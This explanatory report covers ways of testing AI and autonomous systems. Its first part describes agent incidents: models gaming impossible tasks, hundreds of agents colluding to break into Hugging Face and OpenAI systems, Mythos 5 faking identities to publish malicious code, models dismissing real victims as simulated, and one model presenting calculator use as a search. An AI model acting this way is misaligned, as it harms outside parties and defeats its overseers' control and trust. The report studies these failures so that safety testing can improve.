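Both diagnoses describe real causes. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened on a properly isolated network, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the shared supplier as evidence of a problem in how companies buy tests, not of four separate model failures. But the open connection explains only how the agents could reach outsiders, not why one stopped and another spent most of its run trying to publish malicious software. The Tempe crash also happened both because the driver looked away and because the company had removed the other safeguards.

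Anthropic could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's bias, but one likely contributor was a lack of training on deliberately impossible tasks, in which the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. The company had trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without, and it released the second, which staff found more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving out this training a mistake. In a later experiment, extra training on impossible tasks lowered the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 is best.

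Anthropic produced these findings about its own products, and AI models did much of the grading. The company has therefore given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR's other work on the company doesn't provide an independent check, because *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own August report, and the company could have vetoed publication.

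### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search involved far more agents. In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. ExploitGym's developers estimate that, contrary to their intent, 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way.

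OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data.

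About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most had impossible tasks and sought information about how OpenAI would score their work, so that they could pass without solving them. They sought clues in other people's ExploitGym records on Hugging Face. They also assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached each answer, and they attacked an outside company largely to learn about this check, which OpenAI had never built.

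Agents in this attack recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. They joined in because they thought the information would be useful to everyone on the board and because they were generally inclined to help the others, not because of mistaken beliefs about a simulation. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in some situations. One of its researchers suggested this as a possible reason, but METR did not investigate it.

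Individual runs are a poor unit for measuring risk because of the peer pressure between agents. A tester who ran the same agent alone 700 times might never see such an attack, because much of the work required other agents. METR describes experiments in which agents knowingly ruined their own chances of passing to gain information for the group, which a lone agent would have had no reason to do.

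On 11 July, the agents gained the ability to run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers, and they then spread through its internal systems. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in eight days later. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. The agents also used a compromised machine that an outside customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. After 13 July, agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

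METR's remit did not cover how much damage the attack did, the later break-in at OpenAI, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse. Even within its remit, METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. It estimates that its records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

A more unusual limitation is that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that its AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. One analyst's account didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR noticed no outright lies but isn't confident it would have caught them.

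### Cases at other companies

Within two weeks of its Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI reported another case. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular found OpenAI's models had broken into a real website after being connected to the internet by mistake. The website had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did almost exactly the same thing in an exercise from the same supplier, which suggests that a fictional name nobody else used would have prevented some of the harm.

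The Next Web reports that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test. Google confirmed a similar problem in September, which The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible or looked impossible to them. Broken tasks are common in benchmarks, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed. In a sealed test they only distort the score, but when an agent can reach the outside world, they also give it a reason to do so. Checking that every task has a solution therefore makes tests safer and their scores more accurate.

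### A replication in which the models were right

Anthropic simulated the incidents to find out whether newer models would behave like Mythos 5. An AI auditor set up an exercise with no solution within its stated bounds, played the part of the internet and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model at least once did something such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. It reported results from 150 runs.

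| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Mythos 5 stands out, as it did in AISI's test. The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better but still caused severe harm in almost a third of runs. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary exercise would produce, because the auditor was looking for harmful behavior. Nobody knows how often users give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits.

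The models' reasoning makes the rates even harder to interpret. In every harmful run, the model had written that the setting was fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated everything as simulated, and in the other 24% it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. The models were correct this time, and no real person could be harmed.

Suppose a model does severe harm in half of the runs where it concludes that its surroundings are fake, and in no other runs. Its overall rate of harmful runs is then half the rate at which it reaches that conclusion.

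| Setting (invented shares) | Runs in which the model concludes the setting is fake | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated internet | 62% | 31% |
| Real internet, if the model can tell the difference | 2% | 1% |
| Real internet, if it can't | 62% | 31% |

A 31% result in the simulation could come from a model that would be fairly safe on the real internet or from one that would be dangerous there. A more convincing simulation would help, but a tester who wants to be certain how the agent would behave on the real internet has to connect the agent to it.

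For Mythos 5, the real incident suggests that the bottom row is closer to the truth. For the newer models, Anthropic has some evidence from replaying the real transcripts. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its software, Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Mythos 5 itself in about 23%. But at the point where the internal research model had begun acting against its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always continued. These replays resemble open-loop driving tests. The new model takes one step from a position that another model reached, so the replays don't show whether it would have got there by itself or what it would have done next.

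AISI ran replications of its incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as a simulation in its reasoning.

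That advice is sensible for a model like Mythos 5, whose stated belief had little influence on its actions. It may be too strict for a model that would stop at the first sign of a real victim, but a tester can't identify such a model from its written reasoning alone.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement in newer models comes from better training or from the models' awareness that they are being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models' 31% and 33% could be too low as a forecast of real behaviour if awareness explains the improvement, or too high if the models did harm only because they correctly recognised the simulation.

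The models' real incidents also don't support their ranking in the replication. Opus 4.7 was among the best performers, but it had attacked the same real company in four separate runs. It had wrongly assumed that it had permission, rather than denying that the company was real, and a model has little room to make that mistake in an exercise that spells out its bounds.

Anthropic also ran a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated platform, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports the theory that rewarding cheating in training makes such attacks more likely. It is weaker evidence about the original attack, which involved another company's models and hundreds of agents working together.

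Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed any of this. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds. It now runs all these scenarios on every new model. They cover the failures that the incidents revealed, but Anthropic expects other gaps to remain.

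## Making controlled tests predict performance in use

The scenarios that Anthropic now runs on every new model check for failures that have already happened. To forecast how often a system will fail in use, a tester also needs to know how common each kind of case will be and what people will do with the system's output. Testers can estimate the mix of cases from a statistical model of the world or from records of real use, and some include real users in the test. All of these approaches depend on assumptions, which testers can check only by comparing the results with what happens in use.

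### Making dangerous encounters common

*Importance sampling* starts from a model of how often each kind of encounter occurs naturally. The tester makes the dangerous kinds more common in the test, runs the system, and then gives each result less weight to compensate. If encounters of kind *x* make up a share *p(x)* of natural traffic and a share *q(x)* of the test, each one gets the weight *p(x)/q(x)*. Over *n* test encounters,

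estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *c*ᵢ × *p(x*ᵢ*)/q(x*ᵢ*)*

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if encounter *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. On average this gives the natural crash rate, provided that every kind of encounter that can cause a crash has some chance of appearing in the test.

Suppose one encounter in a million ends in a crash. The relative standard error of the estimated crash rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of crashes observed, so reducing it to 10% takes 100 crashes, or about 100 million ordinary encounters. If the test makes every crash-causing encounter 1,000 times as common, each crash is weighted by 1/1,000 to recover the ordinary rate, and observing 100 crashes takes only about 100,000 encounters.

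The saving depends on the weights being fairly even. Suppose 99 of the 100 crashes have a weight of 1/1,000, but the last has a weight of 1/10 because the tester made that kind of encounter only ten times as common. The 99 crashes put the rate at 0.99 per million encounters, and the last one adds another 1.0, doubling the estimate. A tester who happened not to get that run would report about half the rate and have no sign of the error in the results.

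Choosing the test frequencies is therefore the hard part, because the tester has to guess which encounters the car handles badly before testing it. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train the surrounding traffic to find these encounters. Crashes are so rare that the program would normally get almost no rewards, so the team cut the uneventful moments out of the training data and joined the dangerous ones together. The trained vehicles mostly drove normally but made dangerous moves at selected moments. Feng and colleagues reported that this method measured crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary simulated traffic.

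Traffic that is dangerous for one car may be easy for another, so a test designed for one car can waste most of its runs on another. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test traffic to the car being tested. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) uses a neural network to choose test cases when many conditions vary at once.

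These methods give wrong estimates if the model of natural traffic is wrong. Suppose drivers cut in dangerously close three times as often as the model assumes. Each crash from such a cut-in then gets a third of the weight it should, so the estimated rate of those crashes is a third of the true rate. Adding runs narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the estimate. The results can't reveal the mistake either, because the natural frequencies come from the model. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) notes that critical events are rare and expensive to collect in real traffic. Their frequencies, which matter most to the estimate, are therefore the least certain.

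More test runs do not produce events that nobody put in the model. Testing against vehicles trained to cut in and brake sharply would probably not have exposed Waymo's school-bus fault, which appeared when a bus was stopped.

### A real car among virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan, one laid out like a highway and one like city streets. As the car drove, its software received information about virtual vehicles around it. These responded to the car's movements, which made this a closed-loop test. A collision with a virtual vehicle damages nothing, so testers can stage as many as they need for the estimate.

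Such a test includes the real brakes, steering and control computer, along with their delays. It includes the sensors only if the car has to detect the virtual vehicles. Giving the software a list of their positions skips detection and can hide a serious weakness, as it did with the lidar system on the robot car tested by Lambertenghi and colleagues. Inserting virtual objects into the car's real sensor readings tests detection too, and it worked better in that experiment.

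The virtual traffic still comes from the same statistical model, so a real car does nothing to correct the weights.

### Fatal crashes rebuilt in simulation

A tester who doesn't trust a model of traffic can take cases from accident records. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. The study left out crashes without usable records, crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and road users too unlike a Waymo, such as motorcyclists. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace with a simulated Waymo. Of these drivers, 52 had made the first unexpected move, and 39 had to respond to someone else's.

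An outside engineering firm worked out each vehicle's path and speed from police reports, photographs, witness statements and any data the vehicles had recorded. The engineers did not know that Waymo was the client or why it wanted the reconstructions.

If the original driver was speeding, a simulated Waymo that replaced them and kept to the limit would reach the junction later and might avoid the danger by luck. The team therefore started the Waymo at a point from which it would collide with the other vehicle if neither reacted. The other driver never braked or swerved, which made the test harder than many real encounters. The team ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

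Waymo's software avoided every crash in the first role and 82% in the second, as the responding driver. In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided as the responding driver, it did not need to brake or steer urgently. In four of the seven it did not avoid, a driver turned left across its path, and it hit the turning vehicle at speeds 19% to 66% lower than the original driver had. In the other three, someone hit it from behind, as in the original crash.

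The perfect score in the first role is weaker evidence than it looks. Each of those crashes is in the sample because a human driver made a mistake, such as running a red light or drifting out of the lane, that most other human drivers in the same place would not have made. Humans would look just as good in a sample of crashes caused by robotaxi software, for the same reason. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't measure crashes that the Waymo might cause.

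The responding role gives a fairer test, because the other driver's mistake would have threatened any car in the way. But with only 39 cases, the 82% figure has a margin of error from about 67% to 91%. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level, and the reconstructions left out most of the other traffic, which could have blocked the car's view. In some of the avoided crashes, the car missed so narrowly that a small change in speed or position could have caused a collision.

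### Conversations replayed with a new model

Chatbot developers have far more records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. The team took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and removed identifying details. It cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the unreleased model write the next reply.

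An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, invented facts and lies about using tools. The team used the share of replies with each kind as its forecast for the released model. After the release, the same grader checked replies from actual use, and the team compared the rates with the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

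Because users wrote the messages, the test has roughly the same mix of cases as real use, without anyone having to estimate that mix. The replays also give the model few clues that it is being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and about 99% or more of ordinary test runs.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be between about 6.7 and 15 in 100,000.

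OpenAI's usual safety tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the replays on 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Seven out of 13 slightly understates the difficult prompts' accuracy, because they gave no prediction in three of the six cases they missed. Those three concerned extremist content, which no model had produced in response to the prompts. In the ten cases where both methods made a prediction, the replays were right nine times and the difficult prompts seven.

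A guess that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replays came closer than this guess in 11 of the 20 categories but scored slightly worse overall. Among the 11 categories that changed substantially, the replays came closer in 8. Developers care most about these categories but can't identify them in advance.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and users were the same in the replays as in the originals, so any difference in the rates must have come from the replay software. The software accounted for most of the largest errors. With perfect replay software, the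 largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that it generated the replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and says it has since fixed this.

### What a replay can't show

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, in which the tester picks more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then corrects for the oversampling. This correction should be easier to get right than in road traffic, because OpenAI can count how often each kind of conversation occurs. But the replay would still miss failures that occur only in kinds of conversation nobody has had yet.

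A replay is also an open-loop test, since the user never responds to the new reply. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, though it may help with failures that build up slowly. Replaying single chatbot replies could not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, which took hundreds of agents working together.

The comparison after release uses the same grader for the replays and the real replies. If the grader overlooks some kind of harm in both, the forecast will look accurate even though it leaves that harm out.

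OpenAI notes that AI companies usually can't share private conversations, which is a more basic obstacle for outside testers. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testers could use forecasts this accurate to spot a large problem, but not to determine which of two similar models behaves better.

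### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's next step depends on files, websites and servers that may have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems would solve this problem but could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another AI model simulate the responses of the agent's tools.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. To measure realism, they showed an AI judge a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the sessions apart.

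OpenAI used the method before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. A monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

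These replays were less convincing than the earlier ones. The judge picked Astra's simulated sessions as real 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is reassuring, but this check misses any suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

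A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that Astra's improvement was much larger in a test built for the purpose. In that test, which tempts agents to attack a computer outside their task, the rate fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra. The post takes the contrast as a sign that OpenAI had trained away the behaviour it tested for without fixing the underlying problem. (It also says that minor flags were almost equally common in the replays, but OpenAI reports them in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's.)

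The two tests measure different behaviour, so their results should differ somewhat. The halving in the replays is the better guide to ordinary coding work, but it is little help in predicting what happens in unusual situations. When UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises on a simulated internet, the model took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs. After the testers made it clearer that the internet was off limits, it did so in 2 of 500.

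### Putting people in the test

Replays stop at the model's output, but the harm or benefit often depends on what a person does next. The chatbot study by Bean and colleagues showed that AI models playing patients are a poor substitute for real users. Some researchers therefore want to bring large groups of users into controlled tests.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) sets out a plan for doing this, called FRAME and based at Virginia State University. Thousands of people would work remotely through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, using them however they liked. Software would record whether they used or ignored the AI's output, how many steps they took, and whether they went back to their old way of working. Participants would also describe what happened. A script would give the AI the same tasks with no person involved.

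Comparing the two sets of results, as Bean and colleagues did for their ten medical scenarios, would show how much people change the outcome. Schwartz and Waters give the example of a transport company that wants to automate routing and customer notices. For that company, the comparison could show which steps the AI can do alone and which ones a dispatcher still has to check.

In 2024 the US standards agency NIST began a related programme, ARIA, led by Schwartz. It combines tests of the model alone, *red teaming* (in which people try to make a system fail) and sessions in which people use the system normally. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) explains that testers need red teaming to find failures and normal use to show how widespread they are. NIST calls the normal-use sessions field testing, but the participants have agreed to take part and the sessions need not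 expose any bystanders.

To keep participants safe, both programmes use harmless stand-ins for risky tasks. In ARIA's pilot, one chatbot had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting confidential information. But nobody loses much if the chatbot fails. A participant at home with an invented task may check its answers more carefully than a nurse with a full waiting room, or less carefully than someone whose job is at stake.

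Habits also take time to form. Penda's clinical officers made good use of the tool's red warnings only after a month, when coaching began. Testers running a single afternoon session would have missed both the problem and the remedy. FRAME's plan includes repeated sessions partly for this reason. Schwartz and Waters report no trial results yet, so we don't yet know how well such panels predict what happens in a workplace.

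### Scoring a forecast against later use

The most direct check on a single result is to run the same case in both settings. Fremont and colleagues did this with their simulated pedestrian, and the simulator and the track agreed in 19 of 23 runs. But paired runs can't show whether the tester chose the right mix of cases. To check that, the tester has to forecast an overall rate, record the forecast before release and compare it with the rate in use.

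Recording the forecast matters because testers can otherwise adjust their methods until the answer fits. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 went through three versions:

| Version | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 11 of 20 categories | 7 of 9 |
| 20 April, after improving the replay software | 12 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| Final, after correcting errors | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

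The team made the April forecasts after the release but a day before it looked at the real rates. It then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the replays. One had made the difficult prompts look less accurate than they were. The other was a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

Only the March version was strictly a forecast, and its advantage over the difficult prompts could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13). Williams and colleagues published all three versions, so readers can judge for themselves.

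The choice of score also affects the verdict. The simplest is the factor by which the forecast missed, which is the larger rate divided by the smaller. For its formal tests, the team used a score based on probability. If *K* of *N* real replies have a fault and the forecast rate was *p*, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better, and predicting the true rate gives the lowest score on average. This score puts more weight on common faults. Invented facts were about nine times as common as calculator hacking, so missing their rate by a factor of 2.5 raised the replays' score more than missing the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Without invented facts, the replays would have scored better than the guess of no change, but dropping a category after seeing the results would be cheating. Neither score measures how much harm each fault does,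 so a developer deciding on a release would have to judge that separately.

One scored forecast is too few to show that the method is reliable. OpenAI also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it later changed its replay software so much that it could not check them fairly, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company then published forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, including a rate of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. It reports that the simulation's median error is a factor of 1.2, but it measured this by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, so the figure does not account for any change in how people use the newer model.

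Even so, replayed conversations have more direct evidence behind them than the other methods. A comparable case in medicine is Epic's second sepsis model, which did at least as well in hospitals as in the company's own tests. Feng and colleagues checked their weighted crash rates against those from ordinary simulated traffic. This check confirms the arithmetic but can't validate the traffic model that both sets of rates rely on.

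Waymo has driven most of its driverless miles since the Chandler simulations, so its record provides an informal check on them. Its two fatal crashes in the New York comparison resemble the rear-end crashes that the software could not avoid in simulation, since someone else ran into the Waymo both times. But two crashes are very little evidence, and the study did not forecast a crash rate that could be tested against Waymo's record.

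## Limiting the harm a field test can do

Even with a good forecast, some failures appear only in the field test. The expected harm to bystanders depends on exposure, the failure rate, the share of failures nobody catches, and how severe those failures are. Improving the controlled tests lowers the failure rate before the field test begins. During the field test, testers can keep the system's actions from taking effect, widen its use gradually, limit its speed, or add people and devices that catch its errors. These safeguards also make the test less like ordinary use, so most of them reduce what testers learn.

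### Letting the system decide but not act

In shadow mode, a system receives live inputs and makes decisions, but nobody carries them out, so its errors don't affect bystanders.

*EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car that can run its driving software without letting it control the car. The sensors and driving computers stay on, but the car electronically separates them from the steering, brakes and accelerator. While a person drives, the software computes what it would have done, and engineers can look for moments when its choice differed from the driver's. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that developers can also train the software on recordings of these drives, using the human driver's decisions as a guide.

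A disagreement between the software and the driver doesn't show which choice was better. The driver may have been speeding, or both choices may have been safe. To find out, engineers have to simulate what would have happened if the software had been driving, which brings back the simulator's errors. Agreement on a quiet road is weak evidence that the software is safe, because almost any software would drive straight on there.

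Shadow mode is also an open-loop test, so small steering errors never accumulate. If the software would have pulled out in front of a lorry, the recording can't show whether the lorry would have braked.

### A silent trial of kidney scans

Silent trials, the medical form of shadow mode, avoid some of these problems because a diagnosis doesn't change the scan that led to it. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that examines ultrasound images of swollen kidneys in children, mostly infants. The model predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery and which will recover on their own. Doctors usually find this out by repeating the scans for several years, sometimes adding tests that involve radiation and a catheter.

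Researchers began with 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and held back a fifth for testing. The model's area under the curve on that fifth was 0.90. From August to December 2020, they ran the model on new patients without showing its predictions to the doctors treating them. The area under the curve fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

| Test | Area under the curve | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Other kidneys cleared |
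|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 scans | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same 523 scans after a correction | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, 711 scans | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The model failed mainly because the image format had changed from JPEG in the original scans to PNG in the new ones. When the team saved the new scans as JPEGs before analysing them, the model worked again. The new patients were also younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the area under the curve only to 0.51.

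The team had found this correction by experimenting on the first trial's scans, so it needed new patients to confirm that the correction worked. It retrained the model on all the earlier scans and ran the second silent trial, which went well. But only about one in five of the kidneys the model flagged in that trial had an obstruction.

Hiding the predictions also kept them from influencing the outcomes used to check them. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery. If surgeons had seen the predictions, a wrong prediction of obstruction might have led to surgery and then been counted as correct.

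A silent trial can also reveal a change in the mix of cases. In May and June 2020, a hospital silently ran a system that uses chest X-rays to predict which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate within four days. Patients deteriorated after 10.1% of the X-rays, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data, according to *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*. Suppose such a system catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and wrongly flags 20% of the others. About half of its alarms would be correct at the old rate of deterioration, and 31% at the new rate.

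### When nobody sees the prediction

*TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, recommends running a model silently, with its output hidden from staff, to detect changes in patients or in the model's accuracy. But researchers need a study in which staff see the output to find out whether the model changes their decisions, tires them with alerts or makes them too trusting.

In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, for example, the researchers could have judged the quality of the tool's warnings without showing them to clinical officers. But they could only learn how seldom the officers followed the advice in full by showing it to them.

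Researchers could get more out of the silent phase than they usually do. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all the papers reported technical measures such as the area under the curve, but far fewer described checking the output against what was wrong with the patients, and few discussed how people would work with the system. Kwong and colleagues did some of this by timing the software, which took under a minute per prediction, and surveying families about its use.

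Silent trials have no formal guidelines. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the kidney study, leads a project to write some and wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

A trial is easier to approve when the system's output doesn't affect care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* explains that managers at a British hospital group could treat a shadow-mode trial of an AI system for chest X-rays as an evaluation of an existing service for this reason. But if the system marks a tumour that the radiologist missed, the hospital holds a warning that nobody has acted on, even though the patient is no worse off than without the system. The British team reviewed the output afterwards and anonymised the data, which can make such a patient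 harder to trace. Before a silent trial, testers should decide how quickly someone will review urgent findings and who can report them to clinicians.

### Widening exposure in stages

A *staged release* widens a system's exposure in steps, and the system must meet set conditions before each one. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six steps for a model that helps doctors choose heart drugs: tests on past records, tests on records from other places and times, a silent trial, a small study with doctors, a randomised trial, and monitoring after release.

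Car developers also release in stages. One engineer interviewed by Song and colleagues described release phases with mileage targets. A mileage target is a weak condition by itself, because even a dangerous car can reach it. The developer also needs a *stopping rule*, which specifies in advance what must not happen during the test and ends or pauses the test if it does.

Suppose a developer plans to test a car in stages of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 miles and will stop at the first injury. The car might injure someone once every 100,000 miles on average, or only once every 1,000,000. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of at least one in *n* miles is 1 − exp(−*rn*).

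| Chance that the rule has stopped the car | Dangerous car | Safer car |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of stage 1 (10,000 miles in total) | 10% | 1% |
| By the end of stage 2 (110,000 miles) | 67% | 10% |
| By the end of stage 3 (1,110,000 miles) | Over 99.9% | 67% |

The stopping rule cuts the injuries the dangerous car would cause over the three stages from about 11 to about one. But it also stops the safer car about two-thirds of the time.

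The rates used here, 10 injuries per million miles for the dangerous car and one for the safer car, are invented. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers would have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so the rule would usually stop the safer car even though it is nearly four times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's own cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the rule would stop a car with that rate about half the time.

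The first stage offers little protection by itself. Driving 10,000 miles without an injury rules out only injury rates above about one per 3,300 miles, and the dangerous car passes this stage 90% of the time.

Dividing the miles into stages lowers the expected number of injuries because reporting an injury and stopping a fleet take time. If every car stopped the moment someone was hurt, stages wouldn't change that number. Suppose reporting and stopping take a week. In that week, the dangerous cars would cause another 0.07 injuries on average if they drove 1,000 miles a day between them, and seven if they drove 100,000.

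The same reasoning applies to software updates. If Waymo had first installed the release with the school-bus fault in 5% of its cars, the first violation would probably have taken longer to appear, but far fewer cars would have had the fault while engineers looked for the cause.

A field test can expand in stages, with each stage adding new driving conditions as well as more miles. On public roads, the research car in *EDGAR* runs with limits on its speed, acceleration and steering. Its engineers lift some of these limits only in test areas, where it can reach 130 km/h. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance and collision energy to about a quarter, so a speed limit makes crashes less severe and gives everyone more time to react. However, a clean record at low speed is weak evidence of how the car will perform at high speed.

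### Less strict stopping rules

A developer can avoid stopping so many safe cars by accepting more injuries before it stops.

| Stopping rule | Expected injuries from the dangerous car | Chance of stopping the safer car |
|---|---|---|
| First injury | 1.0 | 67% |
| Second injury | 2.0 | 30% |
| Third injury | 3.0 | 10% |
| First injury in stages 1 and 2, third in stage 3 | 1.7 | 18% |

The last rule beats stopping at the second injury on both counts, because an early injury is stronger evidence of danger than a late one. After *k* injuries in *m* hundred thousand miles, the record is

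10ᵏ × exp(−0.9*m*)

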